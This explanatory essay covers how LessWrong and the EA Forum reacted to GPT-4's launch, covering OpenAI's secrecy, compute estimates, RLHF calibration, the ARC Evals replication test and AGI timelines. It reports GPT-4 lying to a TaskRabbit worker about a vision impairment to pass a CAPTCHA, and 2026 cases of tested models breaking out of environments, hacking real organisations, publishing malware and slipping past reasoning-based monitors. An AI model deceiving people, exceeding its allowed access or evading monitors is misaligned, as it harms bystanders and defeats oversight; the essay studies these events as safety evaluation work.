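# How LessWrong and the EA Forum reacted to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023

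## What did OpenAI publish and withhold, and did forum members approve of the secrecy?

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. A large language model continues a passage of text by computing which word fragment, or token, is likely to come next. GPT-4 followed GPT-3 (2020) and the GPT-3.5 models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and unlike them it could take in images as well as text.

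Members of two websites began arguing about it within hours. LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, is a forum about reasoning, and many of its regulars have long feared that an AI much smarter than people could wipe humanity out. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum belongs to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members rank AI among the largest dangers ahead. Most of the argument took place in one long LessWrong thread under OpenAI's announcement, while Lizka opened a shorter thread on the EA Forum. On 15 March, Robert_AIZI (2023) collected what LessWrong members had worked out so far in *GPT-4*. Soon afterwards, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through OpenAI's documents at great length in *AI #4*.

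OpenAI trains models like GPT-4 in stages. In pre-training, the model acquires its general knowledge by learning to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning then trains it for a particular task or manner of answering. In one form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and the model is trained to give answers that they rate highly. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "finished training" in August 2022, before ChatGPT was public, but that it had kept improving the model since. Forum members in the main thread concluded that pre-training had ended in August and that fine-tuning and RLHF came after.

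Microsoft confirmed on launch day that its Bing chatbot, already notorious for hostile replies to users, had run on GPT-4 from the start. Robert_AIZI called the chatbot "blatantly, aggressively misaligned". On the EA Forum, someone asked how this fitted with OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was better behaved, and another member guessed that Bing used a version without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

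### What the report contained

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to 98 pages, of which the last 60 are the system card, OpenAI's account of the model's risks and safeguards. The report gives many details about what GPT-4 could do, including exam results, benchmark scores in 26 languages besides English, known failings, and an outside test for dangerous abilities. It discloses almost nothing about how OpenAI built the model, beyond saying that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models since 2017), pre-trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF. In a sentence that members quoted to one another all day, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for leaving out the model's size and design, the chips and computing power ("compute") that went into training it, how the company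 had put together the training data, and the training method.

OpenAI had disclosed more about its earlier GPT models than it did about GPT-4. Robert_AIZI pointed out that it had described them in enough detail for an outsider to recalculate how each model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) were allocated.

Even the most technical result in the report has a hole in the middle. OpenAI wanted to know in advance how well GPT-4 would predict text, so its researchers trained much smaller models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

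L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, C is the training compute, a and b are constants fitted to the small models, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code very accurately. But the horizontal axis gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so nobody outside OpenAI could read off how much compute GPT-4's training had taken.

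### Why many members were pleased

In the main LessWrong thread, most of those who took a side on OpenAI's secrecy approved of it. They reasoned that nobody yet knows how to make a system far smarter than people reliably do what people want, and that whenever a leading laboratory publishes its methods, it shortens the time left to find out before such a system exists. TinkerBird, commenting under Robert_AIZI's post, wrote "Fantastic", glad that OpenAI had stopped "letting just anyone use this to improve their capability research". One member of the main thread hoped that other laboratories would adopt the same norm. Another thought a sufficiently able future model could write its own successor if its training text held enough hints about its structure, and saw that as a reason never to publish the details of such a model.

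The commenter who gave the best answer in the thread thought secrecy would still slow competitors, even though experts could guess much of what OpenAI withheld. The report's list of contributors, sorted by task, gives a lot away, and the section on predictable scaling probably drew on published work about tuning a small model's training settings and transferring them to a large one. But a rival who applies that work blindly may get the settings slightly wrong, and at 10,000 times the scale a slight error ruins the run. The commenter didn't think a plausible guess was much of a premise "on which to spend $1b or so". Publishing exact formulas, or a list of things OpenAI had tried that failed, might give a competitor a head start of months or years.

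That seems right about what is worth stealing, and it means the benefit of secrecy is a delay of unknown length. Other companies did catch up with GPT-4. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, as GPT-4 was. No one knows how many would have come sooner if other companies had had OpenAI's notes.

The details OpenAI withheld from competitors were also unavailable to people trying to judge how fast the field was moving. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom LessWrong members often consult on the scaling of AI models, commented under Robert_AIZI's post that GPT-4 looked like the obvious follow-up one might have predicted in May 2020, and was much less than he expected from three years of work by researchers he respected. He thought that either OpenAI was hiding a major advance behind its "pointed omission of all details"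 or some large project inside the company had gone wrong, but he couldn't tell which.

Not everyone who approved of the secrecy approved of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI's report gave two reasons, competition and safety. Robert_AIZI attributed the first to pure greed, a wish to lock up market share. He saw the second as a mixture of greed and responsibility, because misuse of the model would also hurt the brand and bring in regulators. He still thought it was probably good that safety was a factor, and noted that OpenAI had finally come to agree with critics who had wanted it to be less open since it was founded. He was more troubled that a "competitive landscape" existed at all. Some observers outside the forums suggested a third motive, avoiding legal liability for text that OpenAI had scraped from the web. The report's stated reasons don't settle which motives were real, because a company that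 cared only about market share would have withheld the same things.

Zvi supported the secrecy in principle. He thought OpenAI's founding plan to share its research had been about the worst idea possible, and he gave the company credit for recognizing this, since its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had just told a reporter that the old approach was wrong. He also teased OpenAI for releasing its testing software for free. But he regretted its decision to switch off code-davinci-002, an older model, on three days' notice. Academics had used the model for a year's worth of papers, and without it nobody could easily repeat their results. Zvi saw no safety benefit in removing it, because keeping weaker, older models available to researchers helps people understand AI more than it helps anyone build the next model.

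### The case for letting outsiders look

Fewer forum members objected. One LessWrong member thought the withholding was the biggest news of the day and said of the irony in the company's name, "You couldn't make it up." Another reported that the common opinion on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, was that the secrecy was horrible.

The longest complaint in Lizka's thread on the EA Forum came from an academic at an American university, who objected to the lack of independent oversight. The academic wrote that a university researcher needs approval from an independent review board to run a behavioural study on as few as ten people. No such board had reviewed OpenAI's collection of detailed personal data from more than 100 million users, some of whom typed in their medical worries. The academic also argued that users hadn't given informed consent in any serious sense, and that an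 honest form would have warned them that their data might help build systems that could take their jobs or endanger the human species. The system card was long, the academic added, but didn't seem to mention the issue.

The argument about secrecy itself came from outside the forums. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, made it on the day of the launch in a widely shared Twitter thread. Many studies have found that biases in a model's training data turn up in its output, so anyone deciding where a model should *not* be used needs to know what data it was trained on. Schmidt argued that OpenAI had made this impossible. By the next day, VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research* described many similar criticisms. William Falcon, the chief executive in that headline, accepted that a company may keep secrets, but asked how ethical researchers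 were supposed to suggest fixes when a model went wrong. A critic in Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 is closed source and shrouded in secrecy* accused OpenAI of ignoring "the most basic risk mitigation strategies".

Interconnects' *GPT4* criticized OpenAI's trade secrets and its safety claims, which no regulator checks. But it praised the system card as one of the best things OpenAI had released, and practically a guide for companies that want to test their own products by attacking them. In *Import AI 321*, Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, worried less about science than about the power of a single private company that controlled a system that would change economic life.

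These two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different details in mind. A rival wants the training method and the failed experiments, while an auditor looking for bias wants the data. Total compute is modestly useful to a competitor but very useful to a government, and the European Union's AI Act later used 10^25 operations as a threshold for its rules on the largest models. OpenAI said in one sentence that it was withholding all of these details. It also promised to show more to "additional third parties" who could advise it on the balance between secrecy and openness. Members who feared publication could consistently have asked for much more of this private disclosure, but few in the launch threads did.

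### Guessing the training compute

One LessWrong member tried to fill the largest gap with multiplication. The inputs were 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, 300 trillion operations per second for each chip, half of that speed achieved in practice, and 90 days of training:

25,000 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

That is about a hundred times the compute of GPT-3.

Every input except the chip's rated speed was uncertain. The member attributed the number of chips to a JP Morgan note, but the link that followed led to a Morgan Stanley note. The 50% was an assumption. The 90 days came from fitting GPT-4's training between GPT-3.5's, which OpenAI dated to "a year ago", and August 2022. Another member objected that this left at least five months, probably six or more. Six months of training would double the estimate.

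The forum estimate was still good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates from hardware and training time that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and marks the figure as low-precision. The forum estimate is about 40% higher. It would match Epoch's if it assumed that the chips ran at 36% of their peak speed instead of 50%. The agreement is partly luck, and it is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because Epoch's method is a more careful version of the same multiplication.

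Guesses about the model's size were worse. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. One commenter used DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, on how best to divide compute between a bigger model and more data, to get 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which matches the thread's compute estimate of 3 × 10^25 operations. The person who had made that estimate preferred 200 to 300 billion parameters and 3 to 5 trillion tokens, which would take less than a third as much compute. Later in March, the news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4* called this fairly unlikely, because a model that large would not use the compute efficiently. By the Chinchilla proportions, a trillion parameters would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, four times the thread's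 estimate.

That arithmetic assumes that the model uses every parameter on every token. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of them. LessWrong members now repeat a rumour that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, with about 270 billion active at a time. If those figures are right, the sceptic calculated correctly but got the wrong answer because OpenAI had withheld the architecture, much as the commenter who wrote about guessing and knowing had predicted.

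One member of the main thread wrongly expected all the withheld details to leak within a week. Another, who came closer, thought it unlikely that most would still be hidden after about three months. *GPT-4* (Matuschak, 2023), a page of personal notes last updated on 13 July, four months after the launch, lists 2.1 × 10^25 operations for training. That figure was an outside estimate, and Epoch still has to estimate it today.

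### Did RLHF teach the model to lie?

The liveliest technical argument was about GPT-4's calibration, on which OpenAI did publish results. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. OpenAI tested this on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The model was well calibrated after pre-training but much worse after RLHF and the rest of its later training. OpenAI published graphs of the two results side by side.

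One member wrote, "My guess is that RLHF is unwittingly training the model to lie." On this view, people reward answers that sound confident, so the model learns to exaggerate.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and now ran the Alignment Research Center, replied that the graph didn't show that. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to answer A and 20% to B. A person who asks it the question wants to hear A every time. Pre-training teaches the model to give probabilities for what text comes next, and those happen to track its uncertainty. RLHF teaches it to choose the best thing to say, so nearly all the probability should go to A. On OpenAI's graph, that model would appear at 100% confidence and 80% accuracy, which looks like gross overconfidence, but a helpful human would get the same result.

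Part of the disagreement arose because some members wrongly assumed that OpenAI had asked the model to state in words how sure it was. Once it was clear that the graph used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, the member who had suspected the model of tricking its raters withdrew that accusation, but still believed that something was deeply wrong with RLHF.

Two objections remained. One member argued that on plain factual questions, training should reward honest probabilities, as a proper scoring rule does (a forecaster scores best under such a rule, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe). Christiano agreed that RLHF probably fails to do this, because the system that learns to imitate human ratings is bad at fine quantitative trade-offs, but he thought this had nothing to do with the graph. The second objection is harder to answer. After RLHF, calibration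 was much better for answers in the 10–40% range than in the 60–90% range, but if the model simply put all its probability on its top answer, hardly any answers should fall in either range.

Zvi thought the graph's shape resembled the way people sort chances into a few rough bins, such as "unlikely", "fifty-fifty" and "probably", and he suspected that human raters had passed the habit on. He predicted that tests would find other human biases, such as the sunk-cost fallacy, growing under RLHF. As a fix, he proposed having the RLHF model draft the answers and the pre-trained model estimate how likely each is to be true. Christiano explains why calibration would get worse, and Zvi offers a guess at why it got worse in the pattern the graph shows. Neither explanation requires the model to lie, which would mean representing one answer as true and giving another, and a plot of letter probabilities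 can't detect that.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

Since March 2023, OpenAI has largely continued to publish plenty about how its models behave and little about how they were built. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent for later releases by presenting benchmark results, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together. Outsiders know, if anything, less about how later models were built. For GPT-4o, a 2024 successor, Epoch AI had to work backwards from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch gives no number for o1 and o3, OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which do extra computation before they answer. Schmidt's question about what is in the training data is still unanswered.

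## Did the system card and the ARC Evals test show that GPT-4 was safe to release?

OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, so outsiders had to judge its safety from tests of its behaviour. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes many of these tests. More than 50 outside experts probed early versions for risks ranging from disinformation to weapons advice, and OpenAI then trained the model to refuse many of the requests that earlier versions had answered. OpenAI called its safeguards "limited" and "brittle in some cases", and never wrote that the resulting model was safe. It also left image input and custom fine-tuning out of the assessment.

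Forum members argued mostly about one short passage in the system card, which describes a test by ARC Evals, a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team tested whether GPT-4 was capable of autonomous replication, which means obtaining money and computers and running copies of itself without human help. Barnes, who led the team, said in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, that this ability mattered because most technologies do limited damage when a person has to decide each time to use them, but an AI that seeks power and runs without a person has no such limit. ARC Evals assumed the worst case, in which nobody would notice such a model and shut it down.

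### How the test worked

ARC Evals connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code on a cloud server, reason in writing before it acted, and delegate tasks to new copies of itself. Its instructions explained this setup and gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. Researchers asked it for plans, judged whether the plans could work, and then had it attempt the separate steps they required.

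A researcher supervised each step, ran the model's commands and pasted the results back in. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a person did the browsing for it. When the model made a mistake, the researchers sometimes corrected it and carried on, to find out whether the model would then succeed or get stuck again. They also staged the harmful parts. In a test of phishing (tricking someone into giving away a password), the targets were ARC staff or people who had agreed to take part.

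GPT-4 quickly understood this complicated arrangement, and Barnes was even more impressed by that after she had tried to explain it to people. The model was much worse at taking action. It could list the steps of a phishing campaign but took them in the wrong order, and its plans read more like a blog post warning potential victims. ARC Evals found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication.

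One episode became far more famous than that finding. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When the researchers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had copied every message into the chat by hand, so GPT-4 never had direct access to the site, but the worker was a real person who didn't know that an AI was writing the messages.

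### How much did GPT-4's failure prove?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the main LessWrong thread that the lack of fine-tuning "pretty substantially undercuts the validity" of the test. Developers train models to refuse certain tasks, or to answer that they can't do them, whether or not they can. The obvious way to find out whether a model can do a task is to fine-tune it on examples, but ARC Evals couldn't fine-tune GPT-4. The team tried to compensate by having the model produce several options and choosing the most promising, and by editing out errors that fine-tuning would probably remove. Barnes called some of these methods "hacks". They made the test more demanding but depended on the researchers' guesses about which errors more training would fix.

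OpenAI also released a different model from the ones ARC Evals had tested. The final version could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. "This defeats the entire point of testing," one LessWrong member wrote. Zvi thought that checking a model, improving it and then releasing it without checking it again was a very good way to get into trouble. OpenAI said in the system card that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the released model, so by OpenAI's own account the test couldn't show that GPT-4 was safe to release.

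Another member asked how many prompts ARC Evals had tried. This member thought the first AI to escape would probably have a malicious programmer supplying the strategy and adjusting the prompts, rather than be working alone on a server.

Zvi was angriest about the word "probably" in OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself. He compared it to saying that an experiment probably won't ignite the atmosphere. He granted that complete certainty is impossible, but he wanted at least "almost certainly" before a release. "Probably" seems a fair summary of what such a limited test could support, but his real complaint was that OpenAI released the model anyway.

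John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised an objection that would apply even to a perfectly run test. ARC Evals had written that if GPT-4 or Anthropic's model Claude had had these abilities, it expected the labs to secure their systems at once. Wentworth replied that by then the right time to stop would probably have passed. Some systems have internet access during training, so a model that can act on its own is already a problem at that stage. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after release, for example by prompting it to reason step by step. He wanted the bar for "don't deploy" set slightly below a full demonstration of the ability.

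Christiano largely agreed with the critics. He didn't think the evaluations yet provided "convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities", and he thought fine-tuning might be the most important thing missing. He saw the exercise as practice in building institutions and working out how to run such tests. Zvi fully agreed with this view and was very pleased that the test took place at all.

This kind of practice is useful only if a bad result would one day stop a release. One LessWrong member was encouraged by a Reddit discussion in which people seemed to take the test seriously, and thought many would have been alarmed if ARC had advised against release. Another member pasted in the top comments from that discussion and found that hardly any addressed what the test meant. Christiano's reply is a better defense of ARC Evals than of OpenAI, because a practice run can be worth doing without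 giving any reason to release the model.

The finding itself was probably correct. In 2025 the same team, by then independent and renamed METR, began to measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. On software tasks, GPT-4's result was about five minutes.

### Was the test itself dangerous?

Other members thought ARC Evals had been reckless. They compared the test to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. "They held the door open to see if it'd escape or not?" one asked. The most persistent critic in the main thread likened the test to spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to see whether a pandemic followed. The critic objected to using live cloud servers and unwitting people, and wanted the test run on a machine with no network connection.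 The critic didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous, but worried about the precedent because GPT-6 might be.

The member who answered most of these comments put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at around 80%, but the chance that an ARC test would cause it at far below 1%. The member put the chance that ARC's testing would prevent it, by giving early warning, at above 1%. OpenAI's staff, Microsoft and various customers had already been using GPT-4 with less care than ARC took, and OpenAI was about to release it to everyone. Christiano also thought the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the deployment was, "much less the training of GPT-5". He considered underestimating a model a far larger risk than causing an accident while testing one.

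Both sides got facts wrong. Some critics assumed that GPT-4 had unrestricted access to the internet, and Zvi wrote that there were "no humans in the loop anywhere", although a researcher had mediated every step between the model and the outside world. Zvi also credited ARC with a different outside tester's experiment, in which GPT-4 helped to find chemicals for sale. The defender insisted that ARC had not let the model try to replicate itself on another server. ARC did have it attempt separate steps of replication, using real commands on a real server, but GPT-4's parameters stayed with OpenAI, so it could have copied at most the program that sent it requests. The defender also compared ARC's precautions to those of a top-security virus laboratory, then conceded under pressure that they were only much better than anyone else's.

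At root, the two sides disagreed about whether a supervisor can tell which actions are dangerous. The defender thought nothing bad could have happened, because the researcher wouldn't have passed on a harmful message. The critic replied that people worry about very capable AI because they won't be able to follow its plans. A careful researcher was plainly enough of a safeguard for a model that couldn't put the steps of a phishing campaign in order, but this argument gets weaker as models improve.

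Satisfying both groups of critics at once is also hard. Hubinger wanted ARC to be able to fine-tune the model so that the result would be meaningful, but another member read that ARC planned to do fine-tuning and thought it sounded like "early stages of gain of function research". Christiano accepted that the risk would grow with more intelligent models and with methods like fine-tuning. By June, Barnes was setting up a safety board that would have to approve the team's experiments. She wanted harmless substitutes for experiments where ARC Evals might be the main group training models to behave badly. For instance, researchers could train a model to hide snide remarks instead of hostile plans, then check whether the usual safety training removed them.

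### People who hadn't agreed to take part

For a larger study later in 2023, ARC Evals changed its rules on contact with people like the TaskRabbit worker. It told supervisors to stop a run if the model was about to interact with someone who hadn't consented, and to simulate the person's reply instead. It noted that these guidelines had not applied to the TaskRabbit episode, which was part of a separate experiment.

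The academic who complained about oversight in Lizka's EA Forum thread was worried about a much larger group, OpenAI's users, and objected on legal as well as moral grounds. The academic said OpenAI was arguably violating 45 CFR 46, the US regulation on research with human subjects, if it had ever received federal research money. The academic also thought that HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, required OpenAI to protect what users typed about their health.

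Neither legal argument is strong. The regulation covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and a grant for one project doesn't bring a company's other work under it. OpenAI built GPT-4 with private money. HIPAA applies to health-care providers, insurers and the firms that process data for them, and a company isn't one of these just because a user tells its chatbot about a symptom.

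But OpenAI is exempt from the research rule because of who paid for the work, which has no bearing on whether users understood what they were agreeing to. The academic was also right that the system card doesn't discuss consent or ethics review for the users whose data OpenAI used to improve GPT-4. It mentions that OpenAI used data from earlier products, and it discusses what the model might reveal about people in its training data.

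### What happened when the models got better

One LessWrong member had listed ways safety tests could backfire, including leaks of methods for making models more dangerous. Something similar happened within weeks, though through a published description rather than a leak. Auto-GPT, a free program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal through many steps on its own, became very popular that spring. ARC Evals reported that the program's creator, Toran Bruce Richards, said the system card's description of the test had inspired him. The team thought someone would soon have built such a program anyway, since work on LangChain, a similar toolkit, had started earlier and independently. The test therefore probably sped up Auto-GPT's arrival only a little. Still, ARC Evals was concerned enough to redact parts of its next report.

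Outside testers now see much more than ARC Evals did in 2023, when it tested an early version of GPT-4 shortly before launch. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the company's assessment of its own models together with an independent review by METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This access to internal models fits Barnes's 2023 argument that use inside a laboratory could be almost as risky as a public release. The main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

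Better access hasn't made the results easier to interpret. GPT-4 failed the ARC Evals test, so the 2023 result was easy to interpret. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, the model did so well that METR couldn't use the tasks to estimate an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

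Evaluators and companies have also accepted Wentworth's point that the bar should be set below the point of danger. METR (2024) recommended a safety margin for abilities that later training might add, whether by the developer or by someone who has stolen the model. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. So a lower bar helps only if somebody can tell when a model has passed it. The public can't easily check METR's judgement, either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

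The fear that a test could itself do harm came true in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

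Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were misconfigured and had a live connection. In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

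In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. By September, it had found a fourth incident and changed its mind, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It regretted having inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote about them. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less serious cases, some on American government websites. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

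Anthropic's four incidents strengthen the case of the critic who wanted GPT-4 kept on a disconnected machine. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But ARC Evals didn't make the same mistake in 2023, because it knew that its model could reach real people and servers and had a researcher check every step. Anthropic's runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours with no person stepping in, and the company didn't discover a January incident until August.

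AI supervisors have the weakness that the critic predicted for human ones. When Anthropic checked whether its new monitors for reckless behaviour would have caught the Mythos 5 case, one set missed it because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Christiano's comparison between testing and deployment still looks right for GPT-4, but it doesn't necessarily apply to newer models. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it puts on its public products, and found that one set of those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so in that respect the test was riskier than the release. None of the four models tried to copy itself or pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, so the incidents fell far short of the takeover Christiano had in mind. His warning about underestimating models has held up better, because Anthropic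 had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its own checks before release.

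## Did GPT-4 give members reason to expect AGI sooner?

GPT-4 couldn't replicate itself in early 2023, and many members who worried about it were actually worried about its successors. How soon those would arrive was a question about "timelines", the forums' word for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though nearly every forecaster defines it slightly differently.

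OpenAI published many test scores that members could cite as evidence. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against about 70% for GPT-3.5. It earned a 4 or 5 out of 5 on 13 Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. But it got only a 2, a failing mark, on both AP English exams, and it ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Robert_AIZI advised discounting the results somewhat because OpenAI had chosen which ones to show.

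Another LessWrong member reported that GPT-4 could answer questions Gary Marcus had used to show the failings of earlier models. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had given GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person drinks some fruit juice, and GPT-3 had continued it with "You are now dead." One commenter replied that the questions were almost certainly in GPT-4's training data, and suspected OpenAI of putting them there on purpose. Someone else had reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. A third member pointed out that the web pages containing the questions also contain GPT-3's *wrong* answers, so a model that merely stitched together text it had seen, as Marcus described GPT-3, should have learned the mistakes. This argument holds if OpenAI had simply scraped the pages, but not if it had written correct answers into the training data.

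A fairer test uses material that can't have been in the model's training data. One member tried GPT-4 on an obscure text adventure and wasn't impressed, because it kept typing "zap door" after being told that the command was just "zap". Another member gave it more turns at the same game, and GPT-4 found and destroyed the bug that had cut off the power.

### Had progress slowed down?

Robert_AIZI's first conclusion from the launch was that progress was "continuing without slowing". A member called hold_my_fish disagreed, and had a sum to show why. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. If each step was an improvement of the same size, s, then the speed of the second step relative to the first was

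(s / 3 years) ÷ (s / 1 year) = 1/3

The assumption of equal steps came from a prediction the researcher Matthew Barnett made in December 2022. The second step seemed to Hold_my_fish about as big as the first, or smaller.

Counting in whole years exaggerates the slowdown. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the gaps were about 15 and 34 months, and progress ran at a little under half its earlier speed. The second gap is almost as long when measured between the ends of training. Gwern recalled that OpenAI had stopped training GPT-3 around December 2019, and GPT-4 finished training about 32 months later, in August 2022.

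The August date matters more for explaining the delay. Gwern estimated that GPT-4 took about six months to train, which would mean OpenAI didn't start until around February 2022. The delay up to mid-2021 didn't surprise him, because OpenAI was busy selling GPT-3 and had no real competition. Other members suggested that the company needed time to build bigger computing systems, or that the pandemic slowed it down. If they were right, the long gap is poor evidence that the next version would also be slow to arrive, and one of them expected a new version every year or so from then on.

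The other replies were about which metric to use. An anonymous member thought that going from 80% accuracy to 90% was a bigger gain than going from 50% to 80%, because it halves the errors. Green_leaf pointed out that going from 50% to 80% cuts errors by 60%. The anonymous member conceded this but still thought the later step was worth more in practice, since a system that fails one time in five needs constant supervision. Hold_my_fish agreed that the answer depends on what one measures, and that anyone who cared about the bar exam would see progress speeding up.

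Robert_AIZI retreated to the claim that progress was continuing "without hitting a wall", which hold_my_fish accepted. He also admitted that his original metric had been "how many years do I feel like we have left until AGI". His original claim therefore can't support shorter timelines, because it assumes them.

### When a release should change a forecast

Gwern's complaint that GPT-4 was only the obvious successor to GPT-3 is also relevant to AGI timelines. Anyone who believed the scaling hypothesis, the idea that the same basic kind of model keeps getting more capable as it gets bigger, could have predicted it. By February 2022, after so many impressive results elsewhere, he would have predicted something better.

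A release that someone fully expected shouldn't move their forecast, because the forecast already includes it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of such a release if AGI is near ÷ chance of it if AGI is far off)

Suppose a member gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance. If they thought a model as good as GPT-4 was 90% likely if AGI arrives by 2030 and 80% likely if it doesn't, seeing GPT-4 raises their forecast to only about 33%. If they thought such a model was only 30% likely if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, their forecast rises to about 56%. For someone who had expected more than GPT-4, the release could be a reason for longer timelines.

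Several members had updated their expectations before the launch. Hold_my_fish had been surprised when no GPT-4 appeared in 2021, but found the model close to what they had expected in the days before its release. Robert_AIZI wrote that it had been obvious since December that an AI would soon pass a dozen AP exams, though the idea would have shocked him a year earlier.

Some people went further and argued that anyone who had understood GPT-3 in 2020 should have updated "all the way" then. A commenter answered that most people couldn't try these models until ChatGPT came out. Before that, the commenter said, news about AGI sounded as breathless as a crypto scam, and only by using the models could people tell GPT-4 from IBM's Watson, which had been hyped and then disappointed. Both sides can be right, because they were talking about people with different evidence.

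### Why Matthew Barnett paid up early

On 16 March, two days after the launch, Barnett conceded a bet against short timelines. He had been changing his mind since the previous summer, so the concession may not have been a direct effect of GPT-4.

The bet dates from April 2022, when a LessWrong post put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years at over 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this was much too high, and bet that no more than one of seven things would happen by a set date:

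- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run using more than 10^30 operations, or hardware worth $1 billion
- a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed
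- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer to bet. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. They needed only a 25% chance of winning the bet with Helm-Burger to break even on average, and Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose it.

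Some members thought the small number of people who took the bet was only weak evidence that people didn't believe in short timelines. Somebody who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no reason to accept a bet that was worth taking only if the milestones were at least 75% likely. And anyone who expected a catastrophe by 2030 wouldn't much want money then.

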